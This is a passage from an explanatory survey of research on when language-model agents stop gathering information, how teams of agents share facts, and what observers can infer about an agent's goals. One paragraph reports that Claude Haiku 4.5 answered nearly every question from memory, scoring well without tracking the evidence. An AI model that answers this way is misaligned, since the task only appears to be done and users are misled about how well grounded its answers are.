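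The rule does not depend much on the agent's own judgment. A simple program that marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well, though this comparison was exploratory. Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these calls by searching the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss a result. This worked for three of the open models, but Qwen2.5-7B seldom wrote down a judgment.

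### Recognising when the evidence is enough

Judging whether several relevant facts are enough to decide on is harder than dismissing a paragraph about an unrelated subject. In *CaRT* (Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination), Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to make the harder judgment.

Their main experiment used simulated medical consultations. One model asked questions, another played the patient, and a third tried to diagnose the illness from the conversation so far. A separate Qwen2.5-3B model decided after each answer whether to ask another question or stop. Its training examples came in pairs:

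1. Find a conversation in which the last answer raises the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50 points, and label it "stop".
2. Replace only the last question and answer, so that the rate falls below 30%, and label this version "continue".
3. Add a written explanation of each label.

The two conversations in a pair have the same number of questions, so the model can't learn the labels by counting.

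Without training, the model rarely stopped, however much the conversation had revealed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples made it more likely to stop as conversations got longer, regardless of their content. The model trained on pairs stopped more often when an answer settled the diagnosis. It did better than the other two on 100 test cases and on 200 cases from dermatology, a specialty outside its training data, though its advantage was smaller in dermatology. The untrained and ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse on the dermatology cases than a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions.

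Liu and colleagues also had models classify 102 conversations by whether they contained enough information. The untrained model was right on 57%, a model trained on pairs alone on 85%, and one that also learned from the explanations on 66%. The explanations helped in the main comparison, but the evidence that the pairs help is stronger. In a second experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way solved more competition mathematics problems while writing less reasoning.

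The labels depend on the chance of a correct answer but not on the cost of asking a question. A model trained on them would ask just as many questions even if each one cost ten times as much.

### Taking the price into account

Zhang and colleagues extended the prompt that stated the budget to say that a correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup subtracted 0.05. The three smaller models still answered at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone. Qwen3-32B responded partly to the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever it had found, and got 66% right, about 5 percentage points more than under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. An agent can therefore score well without tracking the evidence, at least when it can often answer from memory.

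Feng and colleagues leave the language model as it is and train a small separate program to weigh prices. Before an agent starts a task, the program goes down a ranked list of tools and decides how many to provide. The payoff is 1 if the agent has every tool the task requires and 0 if not, minus a charge for each tool. If the choice is between stopping now and adding just one more tool, the program should add it when

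increase in the chance of having every required tool ≥ charge for the next tool

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the agent already has everything it needs, and the next tool has a charge of 0.12. The tool is worth adding if it has a 30% chance of completing the set, but not if it has a 5% chance. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence makes the same choice in both cases.

On 67 customer-service tasks with equal charges, the program's average payoff was 0.400. A method that stopped once it was confident enough got 0.352, and the best cut-off for each task, chosen with knowledge of the required tools, got 0.513. With unequal charges, the figures were 0.331, 0.281 and 0.450. In live runs, agents that received an average of 4.4 of the seven information-reading tools succeeded on 67% of tasks, and agents that had all seven succeeded on 58%. This difference could be due to chance.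 Results in four other domains were mixed, and simple score thresholds sometimes did just as well.

The program makes its choice before any tool returns a result, so it can't stop early after a lucky find as Weitzman's rule does.

### When to ask a stronger model for help

An agent can also buy information by handing its task to a stronger and more expensive model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a stopping problem. While the weaker model works on its answer, a separate estimate b tracks the probability that the answer will be correct. Let q be the stronger model's accuracy, γ the price of asking it, L the loss from a wrong answer, κ the price of each further step by the weaker model, and n the number of steps left. If the only choice is between asking now and finishing alone, the agent should ask when

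b < q − γ/L + nκ/L

For example, suppose a wrong decision on an invoice loses 50, asking the stronger model costs 5, and that model is right 90% of the time. At the last step, the agent should ask if its own chance of being right is below 0.9 − 5/50 = 0.8, or 80%. If ten steps remain and each costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 90%, because finishing alone would also cost 5.

The formula leaves out the option of working a little longer and then asking. Shaikh proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the evidence, the best policy, which includes this option, still has a threshold at each step, though the threshold changes over time.

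This works only if the estimate is accurate. Suppose the estimate is 95% but the weaker model is right only 70% of the time. The agent then finishes alone at the last step and loses 15 on average, while asking would have meant a penalty of 5 plus an average loss of 5. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss that depends on how far such estimates are from the true success rates, and concludes that improving the estimates matters more than refining the decision rule.

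A first test paired the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with the 7-billion-parameter version. Two of Shaikh's three predictions held: asking during the work did better than checking finished answers at the same cost, and the estimate separated right answers from wrong ones better as the work went on. The test used one constant threshold, so it did not evaluate the best policy.

### How far small models stand for frontier models

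Small open models resemble larger ones in some of these respects. Qwen3-32B recognised useless results about as well as the smaller models did, and without help it stopped and answered on only 19 of the 284 questions where it had judged five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even less likely to stop. On Shen and colleagues' five types of problem, the larger Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.999 when it was given the whole problem and 0.429 when it had to find the numbers and act step by step.

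Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently. When the source never recovered, it answered 69 of 100 questions without help, and its decisions to stop partly followed the evidence. But it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its overall success by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The small models are therefore a fair guide to Haiku's behavior but a weaker guide to Sonnet's, and none of these experiments tests the strongest models of October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in *From Questions to Decisions*, had trouble finding out hidden facts, so the problem of gathering information has not disappeared in better models.

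More reasoning did not reliably help. When Qwen3-32B could reason at length before acting, it answered 97% of questions whose source failed permanently, up from 11%. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result.

Training has helped most when it targeted the stopping decision, as in CaRT. Search-R1's training instead rewarded correct answers. When its source failed permanently, it gave up after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end on 45%. Stopping rules imposed from outside the agent are more predictable, but someone has to choose the threshold. Zhang and colleagues set it at five useless results, for sources that recover after at most three. When they tested sources that recovered after five, the rule made the agent quit just before the first good result. Compared with no rule, success fell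 by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B.

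## Experiments on teams of language-model agents

An agent may need a fact that only another agent has. In team decision theory, the members follow the best joint policies, and if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, they can share every useful fact. Language models may not do the same. To test whether they do, researchers usually divide a set of facts among several copies of a model, let the copies talk, and compare their decision with that of a single copy that has all the facts.

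### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the *hidden-profile task* in 1985 to study human groups. Each member receives some facts that everyone has, which favour a wrong option, and some that nobody else has. Combining the unshared facts shows that a different option is right. The members don't know who has which facts. A 2012 meta-analysis of such studies found that groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones, and find the right option less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

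*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns the task into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one example, four agents choose which of three places to go to for shelter. All four know that West City and East Town are well prepared, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only the first agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, only the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, only the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and only the fourth that a massive fire blocks the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

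HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 candidates generated by GPT-4.1. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. The tasks are therefore solvable, and the common facts misleading, by design. The scores measure how well models cope with misleading common facts, but not how often such facts would mislead a team at work.

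Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while teams whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Teams of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents did best, at 67.1%, which was 31 points below a single agent of the same model with all the facts. Teams of GPT-5-Nano agents were no more accurate after discussion than before. How well a model reasoned alone was a poor predictor of how well its teams did, since teams of GPT-5 models did little better than teams of the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

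People find these tasks hard too. On the three handwritten tasks, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% with all the facts.

### Why the facts stay hidden

A team could fail because nobody mentions the important facts or puts them together. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by changing how agents discussed 18 of the tasks. In one version, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. A third version had two rounds in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. A summary and a vote followed.

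| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Share facts, question the favourite, then vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses all facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. In the transcripts, weaker models tended to agree on the popular option before the private facts came up, while Gemini-2.5-Pro would write that a point was new to it and request more information. The gains in the table may be smaller on other tasks, because these 18 were unusually hard for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored 55.0% on the full benchmark with ordinary discussion.

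Team decision theory offers a partial explanation. It assumes that members know the information structure, but HiddenBench agents don't know that their facts differ. An agent that believes everyone has the same facts has little reason to repeat them. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, accuracy on the three handwritten tasks rose only to 36.7%. Telling the agents to share everything raised it to 46.7%. So the agents also failed to act on what they knew about one another.

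More discussion didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same three tasks peaked at 23.3% with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3% with 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven, although the groups worked on different tasks. Telling one of the four agents to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

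Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used software to steer the discussion instead. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The software uses these reports, and estimates of how much new evidence the last message contained, to choose the next step. It can request a challenge to the leading option, an explanation of a disagreement or a new fact. It sends requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least, and requests for challenges to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's.

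Across 12 models, a controller with simple fixed rules raised teams' average accuracy on HiddenBench from about 26% to 83%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 70%. An ideal agent with all the facts would never do worse than a team, but a language model can overlook facts in its context, and a discussion that brings them up one at a time may help it use them. The comparison also favours the teams because the software tries every permitted intervention on a copy of the discussion before approving each step, while the single agents answer without any discussion.

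DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the stronger models in this study, scored 43% with fixed turns and 100% with the rule-based controller. The low score suggests that good reasoning alone doesn't prevent this problem, but neither study tests the strongest models of October 2026.

### How TeamGym finds the necessary facts

HiddenBench gives each agent a few short statements, but at work the important fact is more often a sentence in a long document. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds team problems from 12 collections of real material: six legal, two financial, two medical and two from software engineering.

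Their method depends on identifying *pivotal information*. A set of facts is sufficient if at least one decision is best in every case that fits those facts. A sufficient set is pivotal if removing any one fact would make it insufficient. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if the goods arrived, the price matches the order and the supplier is not on a blacklist. For a valid invoice, these three facts form a pivotal set, because if any one of them were unknown, the right decision might be to reject. If the goods never arrived, that fact is sufficient by itself, and there is nothing to divide among a team. If the supplier is also on the blacklist, either fact alone is sufficient, so there are two pivotal sets.

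Checking every possible case is impractical for a real contract, so Park and colleagues approximate the definition:

1. They take a question and a reference answer from the collection, or construct them from its material, together with the reasoning that leads to the answer.
2. They mark the sentences, paragraphs, tables or blocks of code that the reasoning relies on.
3. They check that the marked passages together support the answer.
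4. They remove one passage at a time and keep it only if the answer becomes uncertain without it. Where the reasoning doesn't settle this, a model such as GPT-5.5 judges.
5. They give GPT-5.5 all the remaining passages and use the problem in the evaluation only if it succeeds at least once.
6. They divide the passages among the team and check that no member can answer alone.

For one software collection, in which many different repairs can work, they instead identify the necessary facts by a limited set of functional tests.

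A model may wrongly judge a passage necessary, and another model may be able to guess what is missing, so Park and colleagues rechecked some problems with a different model. The fifth step also selects problems that a single GPT-5.5 has solved with all the facts, which could make dividing the facts look somewhat more harmful than it is.

### Two losses

The evaluation uses 341 problems and eight models. Park and colleagues gave each model the same problems in three conditions.

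| Condition | Who has the pivotal facts | Average change in success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, facts supplied | One agent has them all | Starting point |
| Team, facts supplied | Each member has one | −22.9 points |
| Team, documents supplied | Each member has to find its fact in its documents | A further −19.9 points |

In both team conditions, a coordinator questioned one member at a time and made the final decision. The success rate of the team with documents was therefore almost 43 percentage points lower than the single agent's, even though the pivotal facts were the same.

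These losses can happen because the coordinator asks the wrong question, the member leaves out its fact, or the coordinator receives the fact and doesn't use it. A success rate doesn't show which of these happened, so Park and colleagues also changed individual parts of the discussion.

One experiment limited message length. On 53 legal problems with documents, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time with messages of up to 32 tokens and 78.6% with up to 128. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain. The 32-token limit therefore lowered the success rate substantially, but above 128 tokens other problems limited the teams.

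### The best way to talk depends on who knows what

Park and colleagues compared five ways of organising the discussion:

- the members speak in a fixed order;
- each speaker chooses the next one;
- everyone answers at once;
- a coordinator questions one member at a time;
- a coordinator sends everyone the same question.

No communication structure was best for every division of the facts. On the legal problems with the facts supplied, when the whole team had one fact in common, letting each speaker choose the next scored 3.9 points higher than having everyone answer at once. When the team instead included an extra member with no pivotal fact, letting each speaker choose scored 9.8 points lower. In 11 of the 12 collections, the effect of the communication structure varied significantly with who held the facts.

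One reason is that a coordinator can ask too narrow a question. On 59 financial problems, teams whose members spoke in a fixed order scored 17.8 points higher than teams with a coordinator when each member had one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one member had all the facts but one. The coordinator nearly always called on the right members, but a member with several facts might mention only the one the question was about. When Park and colleagues added the topics of the member's facts to the question and told the member to report on each, most of the coordinator's extra disadvantage in the second case disappeared.

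The coordinator in this case doesn't know what to ask about. In the team-theory model, it would know what kinds of facts each member might have and could choose its questions accordingly.

### Messages that a good decision maker would ignore

A team member with nothing relevant to report can do more harm by speaking than by staying silent. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 tax problems in which one member had all but one of the pivotal facts, some members had none, and everyone answered at the same time. They saved the messages and had the model make the final decision twice, once from the full transcript and once without the messages from members who had no pivotal facts.

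| Did members without pivotal facts have documents? | Success with all messages | Success without their messages |
|---|---|---|
| No | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Yes | 21.2% | 68.9% |

Messages from members that had documents but no pivotal facts lowered success by almost 48 points, although the relevant facts were still in the transcript. An ideal decision maker would have ignored these messages if it could identify them, and the team's public descriptions gave some indication by labelling those members "context reviewers".

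This is direct evidence that free information can hurt a language-model agent. The experiment does not show whether the messages did harm by lengthening the transcript, distracting the model or contradicting the relevant facts. The results pool GPT-5.5 and two Qwen3 models, and other models may be better at ignoring such messages.

Hearing other members before speaking can also help a team, when a member combines several facts correctly, or harm it, when a member builds on an earlier mistake. When Park and colleagues added correct combinations to stored transcripts, success rose by 6 to 18 points. Removing sentences that relied on an earlier error raised it by 1 to 8 points. GPT-5.5 labelled the errors and correct combinations, so these estimates depend on its labels. Teams of Qwen3 models did better when members spoke in turn, but with a separate GPT-5.5 making the final decision from their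 messages, they did best when everyone answered at once. GPT-5.5 may have needed less help to combine the facts.

### Training on the team's result

Park and colleagues also trained teams of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The only reward was GPT-5.5's score for the final decision. In one experiment, they trained a coordinator and its team members together on questions about commercial contracts. The other experiment had no coordinator, and each member could choose the next speaker or end the discussion and decide.

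| Trained team | Test problems | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a coordinator | 36 on commercial contracts | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| With a coordinator | 26 on merger agreements | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Without a coordinator | 39 on financial filings | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Without a coordinator | 40 financial problems for teams of four | 33.5% | 41.1% |

Although the reward didn't directly measure communication, training changed how the teams communicated. The coordinator learned to ask short questions and to call on every member. It did the same on merger agreements, which it had not been trained on, but its decisions there hardly improved.

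The team without a coordinator also improved on the financial problems for teams of four, although it had trained only on problems for teams of two or three from that collection. Every member spoke in 82.5% of the four-member discussions, up from 62.5%, but the share of pivotal facts that reached the transcript did not change significantly, so counting speakers would overstate the increase in shared information. Park and colleagues used the contract and filing problems in the table to choose which version of each model to keep, so those scores may be somewhat too high. They also ran each experiment only once.

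### Three idealisations

Park and colleagues name three assumptions in economic and team theory that their problems relax. One is that a team can work out the best joint policies before it acts. The trained teams show how far the original models were from such policies, since the same models did much better on some problems after training. (For larger problems, finding the best policies may be impossible in practice, as the complexity results for Dec-POMDPs show.)

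Another assumption is that members know their private information and can report it directly. An agent with a 40-page contract has the relevant clause, but it can't knowingly report the clause until it recognises it as relevant. Park and colleagues link this assumption to the 19.9-point loss from having to find facts in documents.

The remaining assumption, that limits on reading and messages don't affect the decision, corresponds more loosely to the 22.9-point loss from dividing the facts. If message limits were the only problem, longer messages should have kept helping, but the gain stopped at 128 tokens. The coordinator's narrow questions and the effect of training on communication suggest that poor joint policies also cause part of this loss.

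### Equally long reports that leave different work

Accurate reports from agents can still give a coordinator too little information. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) calculate how much checking remains to be done after different reports.

Suppose a job needs two providers who are free in the same time slot. Each provider has one free slot out of 18. Two specialists each read one provider's record and send the coordinator a report that takes one of three values. The coordinator has to name the common slot or establish that there isn't one. It can check a record by asking whether that provider is free in a particular slot.

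The 18 slots can be arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns, with two slots in each cell. If both specialists report the same row, six slots are still possible for each provider. The coordinator may then need six checks. If the first five slots it checks in the first provider's record are all taken, the sixth must be the free one, and the coordinator checks that slot in the second provider's record.

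If one specialist reports the row and the other reports the column, only the two slots where that row and column cross can match. The coordinator asks the first provider about these slots, and if either answer is yes, it asks the second provider about the same slot. This takes at most three checks, and no pair of three-way reports can guarantee fewer.

In both designs, each report narrows 18 slots to six, so the reports are equally long and equally informative about the specialist's own record. The designs differ in what the coordinator learns by combining the reports. One advantage of reporting the same thing is that when the rows differ, the coordinator knows at once that there is no match, which helps if matches are rare.

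A second model covers resources that the coordinator must name before using. For example, a service centre has six appointments but room for only five, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment has its own record, which lists a suitable provider 60% of the time, and the most likely provider appears 10% of the time. A specialist limited to a yes-or-no report can say either whether the most likely provider is available or whether any provider is. The coordinator can complete the plan immediately if the answer to the narrow question is yes, while a yes to the broad question lets it know which record to open.

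Under Ao and colleagues' formula, the coordinator has to open an average of 0.95 records if all six specialists answer the narrow question, and 1.00 if all six answer the broad one. If two answer the broad question and four answer the narrow one, the average falls to 0.73. The best policies therefore give different instructions to specialists in identical positions. Ao and colleagues prove that some mixture of these two kinds of report is optimal for a broad class of allocation problems if the records are independent and the reports are accurate.

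Reports that finish the most cases immediately can leave others that take very many checks. For example, a ten-bit report could list which of ten machines are available, or it could give the location of a spare machine that is in one of 1,024 places. If each of the ten machines is requested more often than the spare, listing their availability answers the most requests immediately, but finding the spare may then take 1,023 checks. Giving the spare's location leaves at most one check for any request.

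### Testing the calculations with language agents

Ao and colleagues ran these allocation problems with language-model specialists and coordinators. On 24 problems with equal workloads, the coordinator opened 1.46 additional records on average when all specialists answered the narrow question, 1.58 when all answered the broad one, and 1.00 with the calculated mixture. On 12 problems with unequal workloads and reading costs, the calculated design did slightly worse than a simpler one. The calculated design is better on average over all possible cases, but the simpler one happened to do better on these 12.

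All 228 specialists reported correctly and all 108 final decisions were correct, so the records were easy enough for the agents to behave almost as the theory assumes. The tests confirm that the choice of reports affects later work, but they don't show how the designs would perform with agents that overlook facts, as the agents in TeamGym did.

In another test, one agent proposed a plan for each of eight problems and two others reviewed it. The proposals were right in five cases. The reviewer that saw only the same reports as the first agent also got five right, while the reviewer that could open records got all eight. The sample is tiny, but Ao and colleagues also calculated that the proposals already made the best possible use of the reports, so a reviewer could be expected to improve on them only if it had new information. A developer who adds a reviewing agent should therefore check whether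 it can see anything the first agent couldn't.

### One agent or several?

When one agent could have all the information, ideal agents would gain nothing from dividing the work. A team of language models can still help if one agent has trouble reading everything or exploring several possibilities.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, members work separately and software joins their results. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team discusses the task among its members, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and discussion among members. The study covers 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and task prompts. The table covers five of the benchmarks.

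| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the average score rose from 0.349 with one agent to 0.631 with a centralised team. Team members could look into regulatory filings and other sources in parallel, while a single agent went through them one at a time. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could often look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, but teams assigned separate members to research the recipe and to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

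Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt if it succeeds more often. The statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in held-out results, so the threshold is approximate. Newer models have overtaken the strongest ones in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the rule holds, teams will lose their advantage on more tasks as single agents improve.

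Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in customer service, with another language model playing the customer. They point out that the relationship behind the 45% threshold was not statistically significant after Kim and colleagues corrected for related observations. Kim and colleagues had matched the maximum number of steps for teams and single agents, but their centralised teams took about four times as many turns as single agents. Yang and Shi instead limited how much text a team could write, based on how much the single agent had written on the same tasks.

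The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed basic technical checks, and about as well in the other. The average loss over 12 of these combinations was 28 points. The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, but the team lost 13 and 22 points.

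Much of the loss may be due to this particular team's design. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that didn't exist. When ordered to change records, the database agent did exactly what the order said only a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such problems and repeat the experiment, but they tested the fix on only a few tasks. Many conversations also ended because the team reached its text limit. In the three cases where they removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while writing 5.5 times as much. The result is good evidence against applying the 45% rule to any team without testing it, but weaker evidence against teams whose members know what the others can do.

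*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for teams. On research, science and mathematics tasks that relied heavily on tools, an orchestrator with a few specialised small models could outperform a much larger model working alone with the same kind of access to tools. The orchestrator's ability affected the result more than the specialists' did, and letting the specialists reason at length helped little or even did harm. Unlike Yang and Shi's comparison, this one used a different model for the single agent than for the team. It therefore suggests that a developer may be able to replace one large model with several small ones, but it doesn't show that the large model would do better as a team.

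## What an observer can infer about an agent's goals and information

Outside an experiment, someone who watches an agent usually has to infer both its objective and its beliefs from what it does.

An agent that approves an invoice may think the invoice is 60% likely to be valid and weigh gains and losses equally, at 10 each, so that approving is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Or it may think the invoice is only 40% likely to be valid but weigh losses half as much as gains, so that approving is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. If the invoice turns out to be false, the company should give the first agent better information and the second a different objective, but it can't tell from the approval which agent it has.

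The agent may also choose badly. An agent that approves every invoice may want payments to go out, or it may want to stop them but pick the wrong action every time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner that looks for the simplest overall explanation cannot reliably recover both an agent's goals and its way of choosing from one record of behaviour. The observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent chooses.

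### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy. (In an assistance game, the human can make this inference easier by acting informatively.) The observer needs a *behavioural model*, which specifies the policy that an agent with a given reward would follow. The simplest model assumes that the agent always takes a best action. Another assumes that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it follows the noisy choice rule from the off-switch game, with β in place of 1/λ. A third common model adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's reward.

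Several rewards can produce the same policy even if the behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate identified which rewards do, and found that for both noisy models, exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy unchanged.

The first kind, *potential shaping*, adds amounts that cancel out over time:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards, and Φ any function of the state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 while a dispute with a supplier is open and 0 otherwise. The agent then gains 9 when it opens a dispute and loses 10 if it closes the dispute one step later. When the agent opens the dispute, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain, so the agent behaves as if it didn't care about disputes.

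The second kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose payments clear 80% of the time. An agent that gets 10 when a payment clears and nothing when it bounces expects 8 from sending one, the same as an agent that gets 8 for every payment it sends, so the observer can't tell whether the agent cares about the money arriving.

If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, an observer with the right model of those mistakes can recover how the agent ranks all the policies available in that environment. An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less. If it approves every valid invoice and rejects every invalid one, its record doesn't show whether it considers wrongly approving an invoice worse than wrongly rejecting one. A noisy agent's record does show this, because the agent makes the mistake it considers less serious more often.

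The ranking may not carry over to another environment. If only half of all payments cleared, sending one would be worth 5 to the agent that cares about the money arriving but still 8 to the other agent. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

No behavioural model is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite.

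An observer can misjudge how noisy the agent is and still infer the same ranking of payoffs. If the observer underestimates the noise, the inferred payoffs are all too small by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

Errors about the discount rate are much more serious. Suppose an agent doesn't care about disputes, and the observer assumes a discount rate of 0.9. The observer could infer a reward of +900 for opening a dispute and −1,000 for closing it one step later, because the two cancel at that rate. If the true rate is 0.91, the pair is worth 900 − 910 = −10. A new agent trained on this reward with the correct discount rate would treat each dispute as being as bad as a false payment. If the inferred rewards were larger, the error would be larger too.

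Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of errors in how likely each action is to lead to each state.

Small errors in measuring the policy can also matter. An agent whose preference for approving valid invoices is weak compared with the noise in its choices might approve them 50.1% of the time, while an agent with the opposite preference might approve them 49.9% of the time. Telling these agents apart reliably would take roughly a million decisions.

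These worst-case results show that an observer could infer a badly wrong reward, but not that most observers would. An observer who considers only simple rewards might never consider the +900 and −1,000 pair, although this helps only if the agent's true reward is also simple. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors but a more accurate one reduced them. It is therefore safer to use an inferred reward to summarise what an agent does in familiar conditions than to train another system to maximise it.

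The agent may also be wrong about its environment. Bellot and colleagues (2025) prove limits on what an observer can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent's internal model differs from its environment or when conditions change, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Testing for costly attention when the payoffs are known

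An observer who already knows the payoffs can also test whether the agent uses its information well and directs its attention to where it is most valuable. Caplin and Dean published such a test in 2015. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains it and adds a stricter one. The observer needs to know the true state and the agent's action in many decisions, but not what the agent saw.

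The first of the test's two conditions is that the agent could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time it took that action. Suppose 80% of the invoices that an agent rejected turn out to have been valid. If paying a valid invoice gains 10 and paying a false one loses 10, the agent would have done better to approve them all, so it fails. If paying a false invoice loses 50 instead, the agent was right to reject them, so it passes. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs therefore can't tell whether this agent is using its information badly.

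The second condition is that the agent could not do better overall by swapping the attention it pays to different problems. In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. The experimenters varied the number of points a right answer earned, and each point added one percentage point to the person's chance of winning a fixed cash prize.

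| Points for a right answer | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 95 | 75% |

Both conditions hold. Each answer was right more often than it was wrong, so switching answers would not have helped. People earned an average of 5 × 0.67 + 95 × 0.75 = 74.6 points in total from one question at the lowest stakes and one at the highest. Swapping their levels of attention between the two questions would have reduced this to 5 × 0.75 + 95 × 0.67 = 67.4.

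Caplin and colleagues' stricter test checks whether the agent has a fixed capacity for attention. If people could have reached 71% accuracy with no extra effort when the prize was 5 points, they should have done so, because it would have earned them about 0.2 points more per question. They didn't, so a fixed capacity doesn't explain the results, but a model in which people weigh the effort of attention against the prize does.

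People also failed the fixed-capacity test when they had to find the most frequent shape or count balls. When they had to judge an angle, the results gave no strong evidence against a fixed capacity, and higher prizes often didn't improve performance. Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort doesn't help with some tasks. In earlier work, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2024) applied the tests to a machine-learning system that identifies pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its predictions satisfied the two conditions for costly attention but failed the fixed-capacity test, as most of the human results did.

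When the researchers changed the incentives in the X-ray system's training, the training produced different predictions. The tests show that the system's choices fit a model with a penalty for acquiring information, but they don't identify what that penalty consists of. The fit therefore does not mean that the system experiences examining an image as tiring.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

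Suppose a company asks a language model to pick an investment and doesn't say how much risk to take. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested whether models have a consistent preference in such cases. Twelve models chose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token, such as A or B, without reasoning first.

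A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a utility and random noise affects the decision. They could read the scores directly for models with public weights, and they estimated preferences from repeated answers for commercial models whose scores are hidden.

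The equivalence alone doesn't show that a model has preferences, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is the same whatever the scores represent. The evidence comes from comparing scores across questions. Buchanan and Foster tested six requirements:

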